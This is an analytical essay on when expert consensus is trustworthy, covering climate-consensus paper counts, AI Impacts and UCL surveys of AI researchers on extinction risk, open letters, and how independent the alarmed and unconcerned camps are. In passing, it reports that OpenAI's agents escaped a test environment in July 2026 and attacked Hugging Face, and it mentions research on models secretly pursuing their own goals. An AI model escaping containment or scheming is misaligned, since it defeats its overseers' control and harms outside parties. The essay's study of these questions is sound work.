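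The first condition holds for HIV. Virologists found the virus in patients, epidemiologists traced AIDS to infected blood, and doctors later kept patients alive with drugs that block the virus. The acid theory also seemed to have varied support, from physiology, the apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, and patients who improved on drugs that reduced acid. But Miller also requires that researchers not ignore available evidence against their view, and supporters of the acid theory failed this requirement. The profession paid little attention to supporters of the bacterial theory, who had lower status, and an outsider in 1975 would hardly have known this.

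Shared standards don't separate the two cases, since doctors agreed on what an ulcer was as well as on what AIDS was. Requiring shared standards rules out agreement in words only. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a document whose key terms, such as "reproductive rights", each country could interpret in its own way. Physicists, by contrast, all use the same equations for quantum mechanics but disagree about what the theory implies about reality, so Miller concludes that they have a consensus on its observable predictions but not on its interpretation.

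Social diversity among researchers protects better against shared bias. French and American laboratories competed for credit for discovering HIV, so each had reason to expose the other's mistakes. Ulcer specialists also worked in many countries, but the companies that sold ulcer drugs had similar interests everywhere. Miller uses an imaginary case to show why varied evidence isn't enough. Suppose several kinds of study all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and we then learn that tobacco companies funded them all. The evidence is still varied, but the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga replies that rigorous methods for weighing evidence can provide the same protection without social diversity, and that too much diversity can make the evidence harder to assess consistently.

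The conditions correctly exclude a cruder mistake. In the early 1900s, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, and several other French physicists reported seeing it too. They judged by eye whether a faint light had grown brighter. When the American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a vital part of the apparatus in the dark, Blondlot went on reporting the same results. The agreement lacked both varied evidence and a varied group of observers.

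But outsiders can't easily apply such tests. Dellsén argues that laypeople would have to become amateur scientists to judge whether lines of evidence are really diverse, and amateur sociologists of science to judge whether researchers share standards. He looks instead for signs of reliability in the pattern of opinions.

### Experts who judge for themselves

Dellsén argues that when nearly all researchers in a field accept a theory, their agreement is stronger evidence if they often disagree about neighbouring questions, because they are then probably using different kinds of evidence and not simply conforming. A layperson can notice these disagreements without understanding them.

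He also argues that a consensus is more reliable if the experts don't automatically defer to the majority, the claim Wright disputed. Even where he is right, each expert has a reason to defer. If she is right 70 percent of the time, she can reach 92 percent by adopting the majority view of eleven equally competent, independent colleagues. But her opinion then adds nothing to theirs, and if most of them do the same, the majority becomes much less reliable. Scientists can avoid this problem by judging theories for themselves at work and reporting their field's overall opinion to the public. Dellsén recommends this kind of public reporting in *Consensus versus Unanimity* (2021).

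### When a few dissenters strengthen the majority

In the same paper, Dellsén argues that a consensus with some dissent is often better evidence than unanimity. Perfect agreement suggests that something other than the truth produced it, as with the witnesses who all picked the same man from a line-up. The rival explanation here is groupthink, by which he means that once a majority had formed, virtually all the remaining experts adopted its view without considering the evidence.

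In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts accepts a true theory with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. Dellsén finds that the theory is best supported when 95 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

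The result depends on how often groupthink produces each level of agreement. Suppose it leads to complete agreement half the time and to a 95 to 5 split only 2 percent of the time. Independent experts would split 95 to 5 in favor of a true theory about 18 percent of the time, and all agree on it only 0.6 percent of the time. After accounting for the evidence from a bare majority, a 95 to 5 split multiplies the odds that the theory is true by about 900, and unanimity multiplies them by only about 2.

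Dellsén proves a general condition for cases where independent experts would almost never agree so widely on a false theory. Some dissent is then better evidence than none if and only if

P(consensus | true, no groupthink) / P(unanimity | true, no groupthink) > P(consensus | groupthink) / P(unanimity | groupthink)

Easy questions are an exception, as with the line-up, because independent experts would nearly always be unanimous about them. Dellsén therefore excludes questions such as the shape of the Earth.

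Interest groups can also manufacture dissent. Tobacco companies found and promoted scientists who doubted that smoking was harmful, and opponents of climate policy later did the same with climate research. Dellsén thinks the few dissenting climate scientists should make the majority view more credible. This is reasonable if sponsors only publicise people who already disagreed, since those people's dissent still suggests that members of the field are free to differ. But it doesn't hold if the sponsors create the dissent. Suppose a company would recruit five dissenters from any field, whether or not the other experts engaged in groupthink. Then a split of 95 to 5 no longer shows that the others thought for themselves, and it multiplies the theory's odds by only about 3 instead of 900. Hired dissenters are no evidence against the theory either, because they would have dissented even if it were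 true.

Tucker's test can help here because he also applies it to the minority. If the dissenters have little in common except a sponsor or an ideology, the sponsor or ideology probably explains their view.

### Counting the climate consensus

Climate science is the best-known case in which researchers have tried to measure a consensus, mostly by counting papers. The historian Naomi Oreskes classified the abstracts of papers found by searching for "global climate change". According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* (2019), she found none that rejected human-caused warming.

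John Cook and eight colleagues (2013) did the same on a larger scale. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 on whether the authors accepted that humans are causing global warming.

| Authors' position in the abstract | Share of all abstracts | Share of abstracts with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Reject | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% | 1.0% |
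| No position | 66.4% | not counted |

The 97 percent figure describes about a third of the abstracts. Cook and his colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers in full. Authors rated 2,142 papers and said only about a third took no position. They rated 97.2 percent of the rest as accepting human-caused warming.

Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry (2021) drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. They found four whose authors were sceptical, and concluded that the consensus exceeds 99 percent. Unlike Cook, they included papers that took no position in the total, because they thought scientists seldom restate what their field takes for granted. About two thirds of the papers they rated took no position, but the figure is still above 99 percent without them. The two teams sampled and counted differently, so the difference between 97 and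 99 percent is not a reliable measure of how opinion changed.

David Legates and three colleagues objected to what Cook's team counted as acceptance. They argued that authors said in only 41 of the 11,944 abstracts, or 0.3 percent, that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. Cook's raters had inferred the authors' position in 2,910 of the 3,896 accepting abstracts. They had put only 64 abstracts in their strictest category of acceptance, but only nine in the corresponding category of rejection. The strict count mostly measures how rarely authors estimate the human share of warming in an abstract. The economist Richard Tol estimated in 2014 that correcting the raters' errors would lower the 97 percent to 91. Cook's team replied that his correction implied about 300 more rejecting abstracts, which nobody had found. Tol did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused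 warming.

Dellsén also moves from 97.1 percent of abstracts to "around 97% of climate scientists", but these shares can differ because a prolific author can appear many times in a count of papers. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed scientists directly in 2009. Of 3,146 earth scientists, 82 percent agreed that human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among the climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 agreed. These results support the same conclusion, but the specialists' figure comes from a small group and a loosely worded question.

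### Why the varied evidence matters more

A more serious problem with all these percentages is that the papers are not independent. An ecologist studying how warming affects birds, or an engineer studying how to cut emissions, usually relies on other scientists for the cause of warming. Cook's raters could count both as accepting that humans are the cause, although neither had tested it. Thousands of such papers could rest on a few studies of the cause.

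A thousand papers that rely on one line of evidence can't be more reliable than that line. If three independent lines agree and each is right 90 percent of the time, they would raise a reader's credence from 0.5 to above 0.998. So whether all the evidence could be wrong for the same reason matters more than whether 91, 97 or 99 percent of papers support the consensus.

The evidence for human-caused warming comes from several kinds of measurement, so a faulty set of thermometers could not explain all of it. Laboratory measurements show that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air has shifted as burning fossil fuels would shift it. Satellites have detected less heat escaping to space at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, as greenhouse gases would cause, whereas a brighter sun would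 warm both. Oreskes adds that the theory has survived repeated attempts to refute it and fits data that scientists did not build it to explain.

Miller objects that on Oreskes's approach the consensus itself adds nothing, because she would have to call a theory with this much evidence the better one even if most scientists rejected it. He is right that the evidence doesn't depend on the count. But a reader who can't assess isotope measurements still learns from the count that people who can assess them find the case convincing. The reader can also check who agrees. Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues reported in 2023 that most of the warming projections made by the oil company Exxon's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 had proved accurate. Exxon's interests can hardly explain why its scientists reached the same conclusion as academic climate scientists.

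Scientists who agree on the cause of warming can still disagree about its size. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius in the long run. A scientist who expects 2.5 degrees and one who expects 4 both belong to the 97 percent, so the 97 percent figure isn't evidence for either estimate.

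## What surveys and letters of AI researchers count

Nobody can measure whether AI will destroy humanity the way climate scientists can measure how carbon dioxide traps heat. Anyone who wants expert opinion on that danger has to ask researchers or count the names under open letters. An *existential risk* is a danger of human extinction, or of another loss from which humanity could never recover, such as permanently losing control of its own future. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers about existential risk from AI since 2016. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI venues about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disempowerment, a question that Kauk borrowed for his 241 language models.

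### Four waves of one survey

The first two waves were small, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 took part. It randomly gave each of them one of three wordings of the question. The 1,321 people who got the general wording gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high answers. For example, the ten answers 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 68 percent have the same median and mean.

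AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes this wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 wave had more respondents. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general wording, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three wordings, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

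Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the probability of extinction at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This is a fair description of the answers about extinction, but it goes too far as a claim about the whole field, since 72 percent of the respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

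Researchers' median estimate of the danger doubled between the two waves, from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose by only about two points. People who answer such questions favour round numbers, so the median jumps when the middle respondent moves from one round number to the next. In 2023, about 47 percent of those who answered any of the three wordings gave 10 percent or more, which left the median at 5. In 2024, 51 percent did, which moved it to 10. A shift of four or five people in every hundred therefore produced the whole doubling.

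The same thing happened within the 2023 wave. The 661 people whose question mentioned humans' *inability to control* advanced AI gave a median of 10 percent, twice the figure for the general wording. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Again the shares who gave at least 10 percent were close, at 51 percent for the control wording and 47 percent for the general one, and a gap of that size could be chance.

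AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at these venues, not specifically those who build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less there. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. They don't show how researchers reacted in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

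### An open question

In the summer of 2024, a few months before the latest AI Impacts wave, a team at University College London ran the UCL survey. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive since 2020 and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses.

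The team asked people "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They then sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, putting some answers into two or three. The largest category was malicious use, with 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse with 9.9 percent, misinformation with 8.8 percent and job loss with 7.1 percent. Alignment and control, the worry that AI systems won't do what people want, had 4.0 percent. Existential risk had 3.4 percent, less than hype about AI, which had 5.1 percent. In a separate question, 9 percent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 87 percent said the benefits are greater or the two balance.

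O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent as a corrective to public debate, in which extinction is prominent. But the size of a category depends on how finely the team divided the answers. They note that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which they counted as four separate categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment (1.0 percent) and advanced AI (2.0 percent) together make up at most 10.4 percent, since some answers may have fallen into more than one of these categories. That is still a small minority, about the same share as named malicious use.

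### Why both results can be true

A researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending human control of the world and still say that misinformation worries her most, because she sees misinformation every day and has no idea what to do about loss of control. The AI Impacts survey asks her for the probability of such an outcome. The UCL survey counts her concern only if she thinks of it herself and ranks it above everything else. So 3 percent is the share who rank extinction first, and it doesn't show how many of the others think extinction is a serious possibility.

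The AI Impacts survey, which also asks about eleven worrying scenarios, supports this reading. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents said that AI spreading false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the highest share for any scenario. In 2024 the figure was 83 percent, while 46 and 43 percent said the same of two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. So when AI Impacts asks about everyday harms, its respondents rank them much as the UCL respondents do.

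The table shows how the share of "worried" researchers changes with the question, though both surveys took place in 2024.

| What respondents said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | AI Impacts | 51% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about AI with the wrong goals | AI Impacts | 43% and 46% (two scenarios) |
| At least a 25% chance of extinction or similar | AI Impacts | 26% |
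| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | UCL | 9% |
| Alignment and control is the biggest worry | UCL | 4% |
| Existential risk is the biggest worry | UCL | 3% |

Still, the gap between 51 and 3 percent is odd. If a researcher sincerely believes there is a one in ten chance that everyone will die or lose control of their future, we might expect them to rank it above misinformation. Perhaps people worry less about distant dangers, however large, than about present ones, as they do with their own health. Or perhaps many of the percentages are rough guesses people give when asked for a number, not beliefs that guide how they think about their work. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because no respondent in either one answered both questions.

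The "alarmed" and the "unconcerned" also overlap. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The share of respondents counted as alarmed can range from a few percent to half, depending on the cutoff.

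The two surveys also reached somewhat different people. The UCL list came from a public archive where almost anyone can post, so it includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. AI Impacts wrote only to authors at six selective venues. About 77 percent of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations. But these differences seem too small to explain the gap between 51 percent and 3 percent.

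### Does asking about extinction produce the worry?

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that the framing of the AI Impacts survey's questions itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They think asking for a probability reveals little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

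The complaint about diversity is hard to sustain, because the answers ran from 0 to 100 percent and Grace and colleagues emphasise how widely they varied. There is better evidence for Dietterich's complaint. Besides the question about extinction, everyone in the 2023 wave was also asked to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among people who answered the general question, which was only about extinction. The assumption about machines should raise the estimate if it changes it at all, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction, so people seem to give a higher figure when extinction is the only outcome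 they are asked about. Both questions had a median of 5 percent, which suggests that the difference lies mainly in the high answers.

Wording affects forecasts of dates far more. The 2023 respondents expected a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this 69-year gap among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. It also suggests that selection may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

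Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She says AI Impacts asks about extinction in several ways because wording matters, and that all four versions in 2023 had medians of 5 or 10 percent. Half of the respondents read about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and infers from their spread that the individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average. But governments have to make decisions that depend on guesses about the future, so she thinks it is better to hear the guesses of informed people than to rely on unstated ones. She also sees a more modest purpose for the survey, since even rough answers are enough to refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

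All four versions asked for a percentage, so they can't show how a different scale would change the answers. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that someone who thought the chance was 0.0001 percent and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reason to think that the typical answer of 5 percent isn't a rounding error. It gives less reason to think that such beliefs are stable, since people with a firm view of the probability would give about the same answer on any scale.

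### Who didn't reply

About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 didn't reply, and the survey would mislead if worried researchers were much more willing to take part. We can work out how much more willing they would have to be. In 2023, 47 percent of those who got the general wording gave at least a 10 percent chance. If such people were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be

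true share = 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.53 × *k*)

If they were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be 31 percent. If they were three times as likely, it would be 23 percent, and if they were eight times as likely, it would be 10 percent.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Some people may have recognised AI Impacts as an organisation that worries about AI, but when she varied the logos and affiliations in 2022, none of them clearly changed the response rate. Of the people who answered one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few can have left in annoyance when extinction came up. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had given high answers and were removed, 41 percent of the rest would still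 have given at least 10 percent. The median was also 5 percent among people who had hardly thought about the subject.

Grace did find that some groups were less likely to reply. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so a sample with its full share of them might have been slightly more worried. Grace also knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only 12 people answered, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

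The median for 2024 is less secure than the one for 2023. Only 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, so the median would fall back below 10 percent if about one in fifty of those invited were unconcerned people the survey had missed. Correcting for a much larger bias would still leave a large share of researchers giving a probability of this size.

AI Impacts claims a better response rate than the UCL team, 15 percent against 4, but the comparison is unfair because the 15 percent includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4 percent includes only those whom O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. The rates are about 15 and 7.6 percent if we count everyone who started, and about 14 and 5.3 percent if we count only those who finished. AI Impacts also paid its respondents, typically $50, while the UCL team offered nothing. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection among their respondents.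 Even if people whose chief worry is extinction had been half as likely to reply as others, though, their true share would be 6.6 percent instead of 3.4.

Critics also mention money and affiliation. Scientific American discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and increasingly sees AI as a threat to human survival. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then put the bias back. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that she rigged the results, but a team's interests can still shape which questions it asks, as they did in both surveys. Grace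 wanted to know how likely extinction is, and O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to know whether the voices that dominate public debate represent researchers.

### Samples chosen for concern

Some surveys sample people who already worry about AI. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median was 25 percent and their mean 34 percent. The survey is useful for learning what leaders in that field think, but it probably includes few people who consider the danger negligible, because such people seldom devote their careers to it.

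The audience at a public event at Harvard gave even higher answers. Before the event, their mean answer to a version of the general AI Impacts question was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

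The table shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the wordings differ and Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction.

| Group | How they came to answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 skilled forecasters, 2022 | Karger and colleagues recruited them for their forecasting record | 0.38% |
| 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk, 2022 | Karger and colleagues recruited them for their knowledge of those fields | 3% (AI experts) |
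| 1,321 authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | AI Impacts invited every author it could contact | 5% |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2024 | AI Impacts invited authors from the same venues | 10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | They were attending a summit on the subject | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | They chose to attend | 40–60% |

Interviews are even more selective, so viewers can learn from them why an insider is worried but not how many insiders are. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, describes a series of video interviews in which current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talk about superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda puts it at 10 percent or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, admits that the sample isn't representative.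 It approached people through its own contacts, and mostly those with something to say agreed. Members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12.

Very small polls are also imprecise. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports, in Romanian, that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 and found that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Even in a random sample of 103 people, chance alone could move that figure by more than nine points either way. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34 percent said faster. The two questions differ, and the gap between 34 and 40 percent could easily be due to chance, so the poll can't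 show whether opinion has changed since.

### Signatures without a denominator

Open letters get more attention than surveys because they carry famous names. In 2023 the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a statement on AI risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) summarises it as a call to make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 more than 1,250 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, they included researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Google DeepMind.

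A survey has a denominator, the number of people who answered, and a record of how many people the organisers invited, but a letter has neither. People can't sign against a letter, and nobody can tell whether someone who didn't sign disagreed, agreed but feared for their job, or never saw it. If only 1 percent of the 165,226 authors on the UCL list shared the letter's view, that would be 1,652 people, enough to supply its 1,250 signatures. If half shared it, there would be more than 80,000, and the letter could still have ended up with 1,250 names if few people saw it or most were reluctant to sign. The number of signatures is therefore almost useless for estimating the share of researchers who agree.

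At least 1,250 people were willing to sign the letter, many of them employees of the companies it would affect. Like the AI Impacts survey, this is enough to refute the claim that nobody inside the industry is worried.

Information Age says that the signatories "begged" the US government to slow AI development, but the passage it quotes is more cautious. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to slow the leading developers together. A researcher who wants development to continue at full speed today could sign that, and so could one who wants it to stop tomorrow. The 2023 statement also leaves room for different views because it gives no probability of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign it if they think the risk deserves to be a priority.

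## How independent the two camps on AI risk are

Surveys and letters count every researcher as a separate judge. Two tests help to show how far that is true of the people who are alarmed about AI and of those who aren't. The first is whether someone who knew only a researcher's teachers, friends and employer could have predicted her view. The second, which comes from Goldman's point about followers, is whether she would have held that view even if the arguments for it were bad. The second test matters more, but the first is easier to apply, because an outsider can look up where a person studied and who paid her and can only guess what would have changed her mind.

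### How the concern spread

In a talk of about 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we should be sure a machine's purpose is one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still cleverer ones. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The three did not reach their views entirely independently, since Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker and the two had talked about thinking machines. But none of them was paid to worry about AI or belonged to a movement that did, so their views could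 not have been predicted from the people around them.

The later concern is easier to trace to a connected group of people. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted Good in a 1993 essay, and Vinge's writing drew in the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, the debate developed in online forums in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky at first expected superhuman AI to be friendly. He does fairly well on the second test, because he gave up the hopeful view he had founded the institute to pursue. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had taken part in the same discussions, brought the argument to a much wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

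Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field then developed. Many of today's prominent researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, say Yudkowsky's writings helped them decide to join it. Most academics thought the subject very fringe until recently, so its members built their own forums, training programmes and non-profits. Donors linked to effective altruism paid for much of this. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises the field. Funding is still growing, and EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* lists a September 2026 announcement that Kairos, which develops talent for the field, had raised $50 million.

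People also move between these organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading laboratories, and it has hired people from organisations connected with effective altruism. According to Transformer, a safety researcher in the San Francisco area almost always has close friends or partners in the same office or at one of those laboratories.

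Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors have studied this community most directly. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that overlapping groups have merged into a single community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. They examine web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the club's favourite forums. Since members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, an official who consults someone from each may hear from the same community three times.

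The alarmed researchers in this community therefore do badly on the first test. The second is harder to judge, because the community selects people as well as influencing them. Suppose 1,000 students read Bostrom's book, and its argument would persuade 200 of them if it is sound and 100 if it isn't. Those it persuades look for work in AI safety. An outsider who later meets 100 alarmed researchers can't tell whether 500 people read the book or 1,000, because nobody counts the unpersuaded readers who took other jobs.

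The same happens when people who disagree leave a group, which then looks more unanimous than its members ever were. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, describes how effective altruism shifted its attention and much of its money towards AI, and how an early member named Berkey found himself far from the movement's centre.

There is some evidence that members think for themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the field's enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) "misguided" and blamed it on what Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers want. Dellsén would count such disagreement on related questions as a sign that agreement on the main one isn't mere conformity. Other researchers who take the danger seriously have warned their colleagues about research on "scheming", which studies whether models secretly pursue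 their own goals. They say that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers and may be inclined to read too much into a model's behaviour. Such papers provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

### People who came to the view late

Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were all prominent AI researchers before they became known for warning about AI, so an observer could not have predicted their alarm from the views on Yudkowsky's forums.

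Russell wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, and in its first edition, in 1995, they already asked what would happen if the field succeeded. He later argued that his field had made a basic design mistake by building machines to pursue fixed objectives that people must specify correctly, and he quotes Wiener in support. He knew Bostrom's work, however, and when he founded a research centre on the problem at Berkeley in 2016, Open Philanthropy provided about $5.5 million. The grant can't explain his concern, because he had already expressed it in print.

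Hinton knew the argument years before he acted on it. In 2015 he told Bostrom at a meeting in London that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. Chatbots had become far more capable than he expected, and he had come to think that digital minds might be better than brains, because thousands of copies of one model can share what each learns. Bengio gave a similar account that year, saying that ChatGPT had led him to cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from several decades or more to between a few years and two decades.

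So Hinton and Bengio took their arguments partly from the older circle and added their own judgment of how fast the technology was moving. Few people were better placed to make that judgment, and it went against their interests, since both were warning about their life's work. But they were old colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other, after seeing the same systems. Their shared evidence makes them similar to the two forecasters with the same radar data.

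Yann LeCun's example shows that people's professional circles don't fully explain their views on AI risk. He worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and saw the same chatbots they did. Yet in 2023 he called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous", while Hinton and Bengio were alarmed.

Newspapers around the world reported Hinton's change of mind. A professor who read the arguments that same spring and remained unconcerned would not have made the news, so the famous converts can't show how often people who look into the question become alarmed.

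### The unconcerned camp

Ahmed and colleagues say that they did not examine parallel communities in depth. The ties among people alarmed about AI risk are therefore better documented than those among people who are unconcerned, but this does not show that the alarmed group is more closely connected.

Many unconcerned researchers were trained to reason in the same way. One contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that most machine-learning researchers have no real probability of catastrophe in mind. In this account, they have learned to work from existing evidence, and many filter out hypotheses that seem to have little support. The claim comes from a forum of the concerned camp, but it is plausible, and it bears on the second test. In 2015 no experiment could have shown that future AI would escape control.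 A researcher who set aside every undemonstrated danger would have been unconcerned whether or not the danger was real, so his lack of concern was hardly evidence against it. The same habit protects science against errors like N-rays, and the views of researchers who have it become informative once there is something to observe. Since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, those who remain unconcerned have had some relevant evidence to weigh.

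Employers affect which opinions outsiders hear. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff comb through papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said that the bar for claims about how good AI will be is "much, much lower" than for claims about its downsides. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf complain more broadly in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Tech Policy Press) that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

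Investors and suppliers have a financial interest in playing down the risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, has condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. But commercial interests don't all favour the unconcerned side. According to Transformer, some companies advertise the danger to present themselves as the responsible developers who must build the technology first. The Los Angeles Times reports a suspicion that the biggest firms want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

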